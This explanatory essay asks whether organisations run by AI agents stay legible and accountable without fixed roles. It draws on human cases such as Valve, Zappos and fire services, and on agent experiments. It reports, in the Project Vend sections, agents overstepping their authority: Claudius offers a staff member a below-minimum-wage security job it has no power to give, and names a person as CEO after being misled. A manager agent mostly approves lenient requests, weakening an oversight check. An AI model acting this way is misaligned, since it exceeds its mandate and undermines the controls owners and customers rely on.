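# Legibility and fluidity in organisations run by AI agents

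## What do roles and boundaries do for an organisation, and what changes when agents replace them?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, planning a step, acting, observing the result and continuing. Agents that divide work and coordinate towards a shared goal form an agent organisation. Some agent organisations copy human ones by giving each agent a standing job. Others have no standing jobs, so an agent may write code for one task and check invoices for the next, and a team may form for an hour and then dissolve.

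Fluidity is how freely roles, team membership, the order of work and boundaries change from one task to the next. Legibility is how well an outsider with authority, such as an auditor or a regulator, can tell who does what, on whose authority and with what result. Human organisations owe much of their legibility to roles. A role, such as hospital pharmacist, is a set of duties, powers and expectations that stays in place when the person filling it changes. Even if agents work better without roles, removing roles may make the organisation less legible.

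That view matters for accountability and oversight. An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Oversight is people's ability to know what a system is doing, judge it and change or stop it in time. An actor can be held accountable after the damage is done, but oversight has to happen before then. Both require someone to find out who is acting.

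### What a role does for people

An invented but ordinary example is the claims department of a household insurer. A pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen. An intake clerk opens a file and checks that the policy is in force. An adjuster inspects the damage, sets the amount to be paid, and sends the file to a fraud investigator if something seems odd. The adjuster can settle claims of up to £5,000, and the claims manager has to sign larger ones. A payments clerk, who did not help set the amount, releases the money. The customer sees little of this beyond a letter with a name and a telephone number at the bottom.

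Dividing the work this way saves attention, since nobody has to follow all of it. The best-known limit on attention is the "span of control", the number of people one manager can direct. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, of the investment firm Sequoia and a member of Block's board, put it at three to eight in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026). They trace it back to the Roman army, where eight soldiers who shared a tent had one leader and ten such groups had a centurion. By their account, Daniel McCallum drew the first organisational chart in the mid-1850s for the New York and Erie Railroad, because informal management had failed on a line of more than 500 miles and trains were colliding. They use this history to support a plan for running a company without most of its hierarchy, on the grounds that hierarchy exists to route information and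 AI can do that instead.

Besides routing, the claims department's roles also build skill. An adjuster who has seen four hundred burst pipes will notice when a claimed burst pipe doesn't look like one, and adjusters who sit together learn from each other's files. But specialisation also narrows the solutions people think of. Meyer (2026), in *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function*, describes a randomised trial with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Research staff working without AI proposed technical solutions, and commercial staff working without it proposed commercial ones. With an AI assistant, both groups produced balanced proposals. So at least some of the divide between departments came from differences in what their staff knew.

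The £5,000 limit, by contrast, restrains the adjuster. So does the rule that the person who sets the figure cannot release the money, so an adjuster who invents a claim for a cousin needs a second person to get it paid. People outside the department also use roles to find whom to ask. A customer whose claim fails can ask for the adjuster, a regulator can ask for the manager, and both can ask who held the post on the day. The insurer has to answer even if that adjuster has since left, because the duty belonged to the post.

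### What agents still need, and what they can do without

Now suppose the insurer keeps its head of claims and hands the rest of the department to agents. When a claim arrives, one agent reads it and starts three more, one to interpret the policy, one to price the repair from photographs and one to look for signs of fraud. The agent that priced the repair then haggles with a repair firm's booking agent and, since it already has the file open, authorises the payment. Forty minutes after submitting the claim, the customer has an answer and the team no longer exists. The next claim for a burst pipe goes to a different team, which may split the work differently.

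Some of the old reasons for roles still apply to agents, because they too have limited attention. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the evaluation company Andon Labs let a single agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It needed tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at one time. Claudius also made many mistakes. It directed customers' payments to an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and offered discount codes again within days of announcing their end.

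Tasks also still depend on one another when agents do them, because the dependence comes from the work itself. Someone has to price a repair before anyone can sensibly pay for it, and two agents that each order drying equipment for the same kitchen waste money just as two clerks would.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which a separate agent called Clothius took over custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because the roles were clearly separated, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It counts this among the changes that helped most, writing that "bureaucracy matters". The shop started to make money, but Anthropic had also introduced newer models and better tools over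 the same period, so it is impossible to tell how much the division of roles contributed. Procedures could plausibly help because an agent that doesn't remember what it learned the day before needs to have it written down.

Agents lack most of what makes roles hard to change among people. A claims adjuster may need years to become a fraud investigator, while an agent needs only new instructions and different tools, which takes seconds. It also has no career to plan and no status to defend. People care a good deal about titles. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey* (2026), a podcast interview about the Block plan, the host Brian Halligan recalls abolishing titles and organisational charts at his software company HubSpot, then being worn down and bringing them back after about nine months. But careers and status also help to hold people accountable. An adjuster who pays a cousin's claim risks a job and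 a reputation. An agent has neither to lose, so the consequences have to fall on some person or company behind it.

Agents also lack the differences that exist between people in a human department. Two people who sign off the same payment have different training and blind spots, whereas two agents may run on the same model. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it handing out discounts, and made the manager's approval compulsory for financial decisions. Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and either of those gives up the whole price of an item. Anthropic attributes the weakness to the shared underlying model. In the claims department, a second signature from an agent running on the same model as the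 first may look like the old safeguard but catch much less than a second person would.

An experiment reported in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) suggests that giving agents job titles to keep the address that a role provides can backfire. A title invites people to treat an agent as answerable for its work, although it cannot be. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group had 1,200 human-resources and finance managers review identical documents, labelled as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, or a person. Among managers whose companies already list agents on their organisational charts, those who saw the employee label caught 16% fewer errors than those who saw the tool label. Managers who saw the employee label were also 44% more likely to send the work on for another review instead of checking it themselves. The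 16% figure holds only for a subgroup, whose companies may differ from others in many ways, but only the label changed between the groups being compared.

### Legibility and what it leaves out

This sense of *legibility* comes from the study of states. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asked how governments came to know the people and land they ruled, and why so many grand schemes built on that knowledge failed.

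Simplification lets an authority govern. A king who wants to tax a province cannot learn every village's measures, land tenure customs and naming habits, so officials impose standard units, a land register and permanent surnames. Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) explains that local names work well for people who know the place, but a "stranger" needs official names to identify someone or something. For example, a road in Connecticut runs between the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name tells residents where the road goes, but an ambulance driver from elsewhere needs the official name, "Route 77", which is the same in both towns.

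Simplification also discards local knowledge on which the work depends. Scott's main example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their rulers could count on. Mixed woodland was hard to measure, so in time they cleared it and planted single species, chiefly Norway spruce, in even rows. An official could then estimate a plot's yield from a table of figures without leaving his desk. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew poorly because the clearing had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil fertile. Scott uses the word *metis* for the local knowledge that simplification removes from human work. Psych Safety's summary of the book describes it as practical, hard-won knowledge that people gain by doing the work and cannot put into a manual. In a work-to-rule strike,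 workers follow the official rules to the letter and production slows to a crawl, which shows how much it depends on *metis*.

The insurer's job descriptions are a simplification of this kind. They leave out what the clerk knows about which plumber pads his invoices, and that the adjuster telephones elderly customers because letters frighten them. An insurer that builds its agents from these descriptions will lose this knowledge when the clerk and the adjuster leave.

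Outsiders face a further difficulty when agents do the work. Agents leave a trace, the stored record of their messages, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs, which holds far more detail than a human department writes down. But a regulator facing the full traces of a year's claims has the same problem as the king facing the villages, because the information is all there but in terms that served the agents working on each file at the time. A person or program has to summarise the traces, and the summary will leave things out. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes legibility as "in limited supply" and says it has a cost.

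Who does the summarising is a question of power. In *TBM 414*, a product management newsletter, cutlefish applies Scott to Dorsey and Botha's plan and distinguishes legibility from legitimacy. Legibility makes control possible, and control is legitimate when people accept it as justified. cutlefish objects that Dorsey and Botha promise a company that AI can read from end to end but don't address who would then hold power. This is a fair objection to their essay but not to legibility itself, since a regulator has to understand how the claims department works to protect the customer with the wet kitchen.

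### Five things that can change

Organisation theorists described fluid workplaces long before AI agents existed. For *The Management of Innovation* (1961), the sociologist Tom Burns and the psychologist G. M. Stalker studied some twenty British firms, including Scottish companies trying to move into electronics. They contrasted mechanistic and organic ways of running a firm. A mechanistic organisation breaks work into specialised tasks, defines the rights and duties of each post precisely, and sends information up the hierarchy and instructions down. In an organic organisation, people keep redefining their tasks as they interact, advice travels sideways as much as orders travel down, and whoever knows most about a question has authority over it.

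Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable markets and technology, while the organic form suited changing ones. Real firms fell at various points between the two. They also found that firms which needed to become more organic often failed to, because managers protected their rank and their departments. Agents have no rank to protect, so they look well suited to an organic organisation. But the comparison is limited, because the organic firm of 1961 redefined people's tasks every week and still had a payroll, a board of directors and premises. What agents add depends on which parts of the organisation are fluid. At least five can be, and the claims department shows how they differ.

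| What can change | With people | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Role: who has which duties | An adjuster prices damage this month and next | The agent that priced the repair also negotiates and pays |
| Membership: who is on the team | The same dozen employees | Agents start with a claim and end with it |
| Order of work: which step follows which | Intake, estimate, any fraud check, approval, payment | The fraud check may run first, last or not at all |
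| Authority: who may approve what | £5,000 for the adjuster, the manager above that | An agent passes its power to approve to another that it has started |
| Outer boundary: who belongs to the organisation | The repair firm is a contractor and sends an invoice | The repair firm's agent writes its own estimate into the claim file |

An organisation can loosen some of these and keep the others as they are. The insurer could let any agent price a repair and let the steps run in any order, but allow only one fixed agent, or one person, to release money. Customers and regulators would lose fairly little. A changed order of work is a nuisance to a reader, but the trace records what happened when. Shifting authority probably does more harm, because legibility includes knowing on whose authority something was done. If the power to pay has passed through three agents that no longer exist, a customer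 who wants to know who decided has no one obvious to ask. A shifting outer boundary can also make it unclear whose agents these are. The insurer's agents and the repair firm's agent serve different principals, meaning the people or organisations on whose behalf and with whose authority they act. Once both write to the same file, a reader may no longer be able to tell whose interest an estimate served.

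### How far companies have gone

Companies have announced much more than they have put into practice. Block cut 40% of its staff in February 2026, and Dorsey and Botha's essay followed at the end of March, according to Munis (2026) in Fortune. Their plan relies on a "world model", a picture of the company that AI keeps up to date from the messages, code, documents and recorded decisions that a remote workforce already produces. There would be no permanent middle management, and employees would hold one of three roles. Individual contributors build and operate things. Directly responsible individuals own a problem, such as the loss of merchants in one segment, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw people from other teams to solve it. Player-coaches do the work themselves and develop the people around them.

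The essay also describes an "intelligence layer" that would put together financial products unprompted. When a restaurant's cash runs short ahead of a seasonal dip, the layer assembles a short-term loan and offers it before the owner has thought of borrowing. Dorsey and Botha stress that no product manager decided to build this. They reserve ethical, novel and high-stakes decisions for people, but a loan to one restaurant may be none of those. If the restaurant should never have been given the loan, their account leaves open who would answer for it.

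Dorsey and Botha describe Block as being in the early stages and expect parts of the plan to break. In the Sequoia interview, Dorsey estimated that at most about five people stood between him and anyone else in the company. He wanted two or three within the year, and ideally none, with all 6,000 people reporting directly to him. Player-coaches were still managers with people reporting to them. Both men rejected the host's suggestion that AI would make most of the decisions. Around the time of the layoffs, some employees were less confident about the plan. Bersin (2026), in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*, cites Business Insider interviews with seven employees, none of whom could say precisely how the transformation would happen. HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off* reports that some current and former staff insisted AI could not replace the people who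 had gone.

Another plan, a redesigned organisational chart, bears directly on legibility. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026), published in Fortune on 28 September, presents the idea, which comes from Paul Cheek, a professor at MIT. His chart would map which employees and agents have access to which systems, who can spend from which budgets and whom to consult on which projects. It would change as a company adds agents, retires them, or finds that they have built agents of their own. Cheek has made a prototype with AI but has not yet found a company that uses such a chart.

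Two weeks later, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) quoted Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, who expects organisation charts to include agents and had heard of "a couple companies" doing it. That seems inconsistent with a survey in the PYMNTS report on ALEX-3, in which nearly one in four of more than 1,200 managers and executives said their companies' formal charts already included agents. Most likely, the respondents meant only a box with an agent's name in it. Such a box does not show what the agent can read, spend or approve, which is what Cheek wants to map and what a regulator would want to know.

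In the working practices described so far, agents tend to have a fixed identity or a named person responsible for them. At Lovable, a software company, a named person is responsible for what each agent produces, according to Meyer. Block plans to dissolve its own hierarchy, but it markets software that shows customers which agent did what. The software, a workspace called Buzz released on 21 July 2026, puts people and agents in the same channels. *Jack Dorsey's Block takes on Slack with Buzz* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each agent there has its own cryptographic identity and defined permissions, and PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026) adds that the software logs every action under that identity.

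Project Vend had fixed posts too, and Anthropic assigned them. By December 2025 the agents were serving San Francisco, New York and London. The models behind them are now more than a year old, so their confusion over authority is more instructive than their commercial blunders, which are weak evidence of what current agents can do. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea only when a colleague pointed out that it had no power to employ anyone. It had less room to overstep on purchases, because Anthropic gave it no access to a payment interface and a person had to approve each order. The post of chief executive had no such safeguard. During a vote on what to call the new CEO agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had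 backed a particular name. Claudius then confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job. The people running the experiment had to return the post to the agent, Seymour Cash.

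## How have human organisations with changing roles stayed accountable?

Anthropic could restore Seymour Cash as chief executive because the post existed and the people running the shop knew who was supposed to hold it. Many human groups have tried to do without posts, and the classic account of what tends to follow comes from the American women's liberation movement.

### Freeman's argument

Jo Freeman helped found Chicago's first women's liberation group in 1967. Many groups in the movement had no leaders or formal rules because their members found society and the political Left controlling. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) argued that the lack of structure hid power without getting rid of it.

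She starts by claiming that people in any group that meets for any length of time settle into some pattern of who does what and who listens to whom, because they differ in talent, temperament and background. A group that refuses to write rules down still has such a pattern, and if it has no formal structure, the informal one governs everything.

That informal structure usually consists of friends who talk between meetings, trust each other's judgement and consult each other before a decision. If the group has no other channel of communication, theirs is the only one. Without anyone planning it, they become an elite, which Freeman defines as a small group with power over a larger one that it usually doesn't answer to. People join through whatever makes them friends with its members, which in many cities once meant being married to a man of the New Left. Joining also took time, so a woman with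 a full-time job could rarely attend enough meetings to be heard.

Accountability then fails for two reasons. Members outside the elite don't know how the group reaches decisions, so they have little to object to. The group also can't take away the elite's power, because it never granted that power. Freeman thinks people who want to keep their influence will usually try to behave responsibly, but the group can't make them. The movement had a similar problem with the press. Journalists who wanted its view found no spokeswoman, so they turned to well-known women whom the movement had not appointed and could not dismiss.

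Freeman acknowledges that a careful observer at a small meeting can tell who is influencing whom, but an auditor who was not there cannot observe this. She also acknowledges that some unstructured groups get things done. These groups have a narrow task, such as putting out a newspaper, and about five like-minded members who talk constantly and can do each other's work. The task determines what they do next, so it serves as their structure.

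Freeman's remedy is to make the structure explicit. Friends will still talk between meetings, but other members will have a way to challenge them. She says the group should delegate specific authority to specific people for specific tasks and make them answer to those who chose them. It should also rotate the tasks, but slowly enough for people to learn them. These rules would regularly change who holds authority, so her objection to hidden structure does not extend to structure that changes.

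Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that Freeman had maligned a valid strategy, since small groups of friends protect people from the domination they meet in large organisations. This is a reasonable defence of a discussion group, which Freeman also thought could stay loosely structured, but it is weaker for an organisation that pays claims or approves loans, because its decisions affect people outside the group.

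### Valve's hidden managers

Freeman was writing from experience of one movement. Valve, which makes video games and runs the online shop Steam, offers a test in a business. Valve's *Handbook for New Employees* (2012), published when the company had 293 employees, says that nobody has a manager or a fixed job description. Employees choose all their own projects and wheel their desks over to join temporary teams, called cabals. A lead often emerges who keeps the whole project in mind so that others can check decisions against it. Valve accepts that "structure happens" but wants it to be temporary, because lasting hierarchies start to serve themselves. Once a year, the members of each project group rank one another on skill, output and contribution, and Valve pools the rankings to set pay.

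The economist Yanis Varoufakis, who worked at Valve, defended the system in *Why Valve?* (2012), comparing the movement of desks to the movement of prices. An employee who sees that a colleague has moved their desk to the fourth floor learns something about both the project there and the one the colleague left. He thinks social convention, the freedom to choose interesting work, and careful hiring keep people from idling without a boss. His account explains well how Valve's employees interpret one another's choices, but it doesn't help customers, who cannot see the desks.

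Some insiders also found the company hard to understand. Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware engineer whom Valve laid off with her team, described "a hidden layer of powerful management structure" that reminded her of high school. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve's flat structure leads to cliques, says ex-employee*, she recalls old-timers rejecting her recruits as a poor fit with the culture. The company owned a machine shop with millions of dollars of equipment but would not hire a machinist at $40,000 a year to run it. She thought the flat structure probably worked for about 20 people and broke down at 300.

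Ellsworth admitted to some bitterness, but later interviews by the investigative channel People Make Games, summarised in PC Gamer's *Valve's unusual corporate structure causes its problems, report suggests*, support parts of her account. Valve had no managers to explain how staff should judge each other or how the rankings would affect pay. A former employee noticed that people took on risky projects early in the year and returned to well-known ones as the review approached. Another said that the founder, Gabe Newell, had "railroaded" a team into accepting his view of what Steam should sell. When independent developers withdrew their games over Valve's silence on Black Lives Matter, months of internal discussion produced no statement. Some employees blamed the leadership for deciding to stay silent, but more thought there had been too little leadership to reach a decision. This fits Freeman's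 argument closely, since employees could not agree on whether anyone had decided.

Valve has still prospered. In 2012 it reported a higher profit per employee than Google, Amazon or Microsoft. But it has long been able to survive on income from Steam without shipping another game, so its profits are weak evidence of how well it makes decisions. Valve also admits in its handbook that, without managers' checks, a bad hire can do a lot of damage before anyone acts. It later gave up part of its founding idea. Robin Walker, a designer at Valve, said staff had been wrong to think people are happiest on the project they most want to do, and that they agreed to work together on one big game, *Half-Life: Alyx* (quoted in Kotaku Australia).

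### Zappos and holacracy

In 2013 Zappos, an online shoe retailer that Amazon owns, began to adopt holacracy, a system that replaces managers with written roles grouped into "circles". Each circle holds regular governance meetings where any member can propose changing a role's duties, and the change goes ahead if the group consents. Lee and Edmondson (2017), in *Self-managing organizations*, call these role definitions "highly formalized, yet flexible". Within two years the average employee had gone from one role to 7.4, mostly because roles had become more narrowly defined. This was close to Freeman's remedy, with explicit rules for making decisions and authority that the group could revise.

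Some Zappos employees benefited from holacracy. *How a Radical Shift Left Zappos Reeling* (Reingold, 2016) describes Derek Noel, a customer service worker whose manager had blocked his transfer. Under holacracy the manager could no longer block it, and Noel moved to a team that plans events. Quiet people also benefited, because the meetings required everyone to speak.

Others were unhappy. In 2015 Zappos's chief executive, Tony Hsieh, asked all 1,500 employees to commit to self-management or leave with a generous payment. 18% took the money and another 11% left without it. The next year the company's scores fell on 48 of the 58 questions in Fortune's survey of workplaces, and its result was particularly bad on whether managers avoid playing favourites. One employee wrote that favouritism had "somehow found power" in the new system. A former sales planner said that some managers had tried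 to rebuild their old positions inside it.

The written roles also left out some of the most important powers. Holacracy had no process for setting pay, so Zappos invented one that paid people for skills they could prove. Each employee had 100 "people points" to divide among circles. The nominal head of a circle, called a lead link, could not give orders but could still do a lot to end someone's job. Some employees reported that lead links would not approve as many points as they needed, and someone who could not place enough points might end up on "the Beach", a holding area for people without enough work, and eventually have to leave.

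Hsieh blamed the "psychological baggage" of the old system and regretted only that he had not moved faster. Brian Robertson, who devised holacracy, told Reingold that it takes five to ten years to become established and that he does not judge it by end results, which makes his view very hard to disprove. A better defence is that Zappos was also changing its sales strategy and moving its website onto Amazon's systems, so holacracy cannot be blamed for all of the departures and low morale.

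Zappos eventually brought back managers and dropped its rigid meetings, according to Quartz's *Zappos has quietly backed away from holacracy*. It kept its circles, which numbered about 460 and contained 4,700 roles, and made teams run like small businesses with their own profit-and-loss statements. An outsider could then judge a team by its profit or loss and ask a manager about it, which is easier than following 4,700 role definitions that might change at the next meeting.

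Lee and Edmondson also describe Morning Star, a tomato processor that likewise has no managers directing its work. Employees sign agreements with one another that set out their duties, goals and performance measures, and renegotiate them at least once a year. Elected committees decide on pay and disputes, whereas holacracy in its original form did not specify who should.

### When the frame stays and the people change

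Firefighters cannot hold a meeting to settle roles during a fire, so they use the Incident Command System. It began in American wildland firefighting and spread to the country's urban fire services in the 1980s, according to Firehouse's *Introduction to Incident Management System*. The system divides the response to any emergency into the same five functions. Command sets the goals, operations fights the fire, planning tracks the situation and the available resources, logistics supplies equipment, and finance records the costs.

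As Vendrell explains, one person can cover all five functions in a small incident, while a large one may need a full staff. The first captain to reach a kitchen fire takes command and holds every function. If the fire spreads to the flats above, the captain appoints someone to run operations, then perhaps someone to run planning, and keeps the rest. When a more senior officer arrives and takes over, the captain briefs that officer and moves to another post. As the fire dies down, the posts close one by one and their duties return to the commander. Whatever the size of the incident, each function has exactly one holder and each firefighter has one supervisor.

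Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how a fire department used the system and identified four ways its structure changes. The structure grows as crews arrive. People switch roles as needs change. Authority over a decision can move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank, so a firefighter who understands chemicals may direct the response to a leaking tank. When an approach fails, the commander can pull everyone back and reorganise the response. Crews may also improvise, as long as they stay within the commander's goals and keep their supervisors informed.

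The study covers one department and has no comparison group, so it explains how the system can work but not how much better it works than another. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, concluded that the system works best when responders belong to the same community and the demands are routine for them. It works less well in disasters with many volunteers and agencies that have never trained together.

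In hospitals, too, people who barely know each other have to work together quickly. *Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) follows an emergency department through a redesign, using observation, interviews and patient records. Before the redesign, any nurse could work with any doctor. This was flexible, but doctors and nurses were not accountable to one another for a patient's progress, understood the work differently, and found it awkward to follow up with each other. The hospital then divided the department into "pods", each with places for a few doctors and nurses, who were jointly responsible for the pod's patients. The people in those places still changed from shift to shift, but they began to set priorities together, update each other and help when someone fell behind.

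The time patients spent in the department fell by 40%. This figure compares one hospital before and after a change, so other things may have contributed. The old department also had roles, since everyone knew what a nurse does, but it had no small, bounded group with a shared duty to particular patients.

Well-known roles help film crews of near-strangers work together for a few weeks at a time. Beth Bechky worked on film sets as a production assistant to research *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips* (2006). A gaffer, who is in charge of lighting, does much the same job on every set, so a newcomer knows whom to ask about a lamp. Crews work out the details as they go, and Bechky found that they taught each other what a role required through effusive thanks, polite reprimands and jokes. Crew members find their next job through people from the last one, so a bad reputation makes it harder to get work.

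The human organisation most like a team of AI agents may be the "flash organisation", which Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) tested in *Flash Organizations*. Their software held an organisational chart and hired freelancers online to fill its roles. Three such organisations produced an app for ambulance crews, a card game and a web tool for planning workshops. Each role existed before anyone filled it, so a replacement could pick up the work. Members could also propose changes to the chart, using a method borrowed from version control, which programmers use to review and record changes to shared code. A change took effect once someone with authority over that part of the organisation accepted it. The structure could therefore change all the time, and an outsider could still look up what it had been on a given day and who had approved it.

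### Rules that help and rules that restrain

Firefighters and Zappos employees both worked under detailed rules, but many at Zappos hated theirs. One senior human-resources manager, who later changed their mind, told Reingold that holacracy "felt icky" because it was so focused on the rules of the game. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that people at other organisations also called the system mechanistic and dehumanising.

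Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, offer an explanation that separates how many rules an organisation has from what kind they are. Coercive rules are meant to force compliance from people the organisation doesn't trust. Enabling rules help people do the work and cope with surprises. In Adler and Borys's account, people working under enabling rules can repair a procedure when it breaks down, see the reasons behind it, see how their part fits into the whole, and depart from the procedure when the case calls for it. The fire crews' permission to improvise within the commander's goals is enabling in this sense.

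The distinction concerns the people doing the work, whose interests differ somewhat from an outsider's. In the insurer's claims department, the rule that an adjuster cannot release the money is there to stop adjusters who want to break it, so it would protect nobody if they could "repair" it themselves. An accountable organisation therefore probably needs enabling rules for how people do the work and some coercive ones for authority and money. The fire service has both, since a crew can change how it attacks a fire but cannot decide to work without a commander.

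The successful cases left much open, including who was on the team and often what they did next, but fixed what each role covered and which person or group was responsible for each piece of work. The fire service and the flash organisations also fixed how the structure itself could change. Valve fixed very little of this. Zappos fixed the roles and how to change them, but for some time left pay and job security to be decided elsewhere.

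### What may not carry over to agents

Each of these structures relies on knowledge that people bring with them. A firefighter who hears that someone else now runs operations knows from years of training what that implies. An AI agent may also infer a lot from a role's name, because its model was trained on a great deal of text about fire services and hospitals. The name is less likely to convey the unwritten knowledge that Scott called *metis*, or the local details that film crews pass on through jokes.

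Fear of sanctions carries over least to AI agents, since they have no job or reputation to lose. Copying a film crew's roles would therefore divide the work without the pressure that keeps people to their roles. Something else, such as a limit on what each agent can do, would have to replace that pressure.

It is harder to judge how well the hospital result applies to agents. Pods made it clear who was responsible for each patient, which should help agents as much as people. They also made it less awkward for nurses to chase doctors, a problem agents don't have. The study cannot separate the two effects, so it gives no good reason to expect a 40% gain from putting agents into pods.

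Part of Freeman's argument applies to agents. She warned about members who control something the group needs, such as a husband's printing press. An agent that happens to have the claim file open, or has the only access to the payment system, could gain influence over the others in much the same way. Her account of how elites form does not apply directly, because it depends on friendships and spare time, which agents don't have.

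Her conditions for a group to work without formal structure also fit agents rather well. Several copies of one model with a single narrow task are alike, can do each other's work and can exchange messages constantly. Such a team might perform well without formal roles. It would then have little reason of its own to record who decided what, even though a customer whose claim it refused would need to know.

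## Do teams of AI agents work better without fixed roles?

Researchers can test this more directly with agents than at Valve or Zappos, because they can give the same task to the same model under several forms of organisation and compare the results. Experiments up to late 2026 suggest that agents gain more from seeing each other's finished work than from choosing their own roles, and that many tasks don't need a team.

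### How a team forms without assigned roles

Suppose the insurer keeps eight idle agents and gives none of them a job. A claim for a burst pipe arrives, and the software copies it to a shared record, often called a blackboard, which every agent can read and add to. The first agent reads the claim, decides to check what the policy covers, and writes down its answer. The second reads both, notices that nobody has priced the repair, and prices it. The third compares the photographs with older claims for signs of fraud. The other five read everything, find nothing useful to add, and abstain. The software then turns the contributions into a decision and disbands the team.

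Agents in a team without fixed roles may give themselves titles, such as "water damage estimator", but these are not lasting roles, because no duties remain for a successor to take over.

Designers can allow more or less of this freedom. At one extreme, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers give every agent a persona, an objective and rules for interacting. At the other, they put agents into an open-ended environment and watch which groups and conventions emerge. The survey notes that the distinction isn't absolute, because teams with assigned roles regularly behave in ways that nobody designed. Self-organising teams have also been given longer jobs, such as the long-running scientific experiments in *AutoScientists* (2026).

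### What designers keep fixed

The first well-known agent teams had fixed roles. MetaGPT, released in 2023, copied the procedures of a software company. One agent played the product manager and wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design, an engineer wrote the code, and each passed its work to the next. An outsider could easily tell which stage a project had reached and which agent had produced what. But every project went through the same stages, and no agent could supply a skill that the roles didn't cover.

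Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Skills to Talent*, let the team change to suit the project. In their system, OneManCompany, the only person is the chief executive, who starts with four agents, including a human-resources manager and a chief operating officer. When a project needs a missing skill, the human-resources agent searches a "Talent Market" of ready-made agents, each with its own role, instructions and tools, and gives the chief executive a shortlist. A supervising agent splits the project into tasks, and can split it differently if the results disappoint. A reviewer must accept a task's result before later tasks can build on it. The system removes any agent that keeps failing its performance reviews and looks for a replacement.

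OneManCompany had a success rate of 84.67% on PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects, about 15 percentage points above the best result in the benchmark's original paper. But this is weak evidence for teams that change. The human-resources agent hired three specialists at the start of the first project, so the benchmark seems mostly to have tested a small standing team with a strict reviewer. The systems it beat also ran on different models, and Yu and colleagues did not test which parts of their system mattered by removing them one at a time.

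*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of agreements when a team's members change. For example, two coding agents may agree that one will review the other's changes to shared code, but an agent that later replaces the reviewer won't know about the agreement. In Relic, an agent can propose a rule after a failure like this. If the proposal passes a check and wins approval, the software applies the rule to whoever holds the reviewer's role, including a new agent with an empty memory. Members can later revise or retire the rule.

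Du and colleagues tested whether such rules outlast the agents that wrote them by giving the rules to fresh agents working on a new product. The agents' software scored 25.4% for correct behaviour when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. In a separate comparison across ten software projects and three models, teams that could make rules fully met 19.76% of the groups of requirements, against 14.06% for similar teams that could not. The rule-making teams also used about 70% more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. About 87% of the rules that stayed in use covered reviewing, merging and releasing code, and the evidence needed for those steps. So when agents could choose what to formalise, they mostly made rules for the handoff from one agent's private work to the shared product.

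Relic is more like the fire service than like Valve, because the duties stay with the post. Neither Relic nor OneManCompany removes roles, so neither can show whether agents work better without them.

### Dochkina's experiment

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026), by a single researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, is the largest test of free roles. It reports about 25,000 runs, although the breakdown by series adds up to roughly 20,800. The runs cover eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The easiest tasks involved a single field, such as checking the security of one software interface. The hardest had no single right answer and involved people with conflicting interests, such as a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief fighting over resources.

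Dochkina tried eight protocols (rules for how the agents coordinate) and gives detailed results for four. In a pilot, Dochkina compared these four using eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent knows before it starts work | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to all the others, which then work at the same time | The coordinator's plan | 0.640 |
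| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order, and each chooses a role or abstains | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce a role at once, then make a final choice | What the others intend to do | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once | Which roles agents took on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The Sequential setup scored 44% higher than the Shared setup. Agents in the Shared setup could not tell what the others were doing at that moment, so they duplicated one another's roles.

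The main comparison was between Sequential and Coordinator, with 16 agents and tasks that had several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875, 14% higher than Coordinator's 0.767. Sequential's lead was about 12% with DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A separate model scored each answer from one to four on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, and Dochkina divided the total by 16. The difference with Claude was therefore about 1.7 points out of 16.

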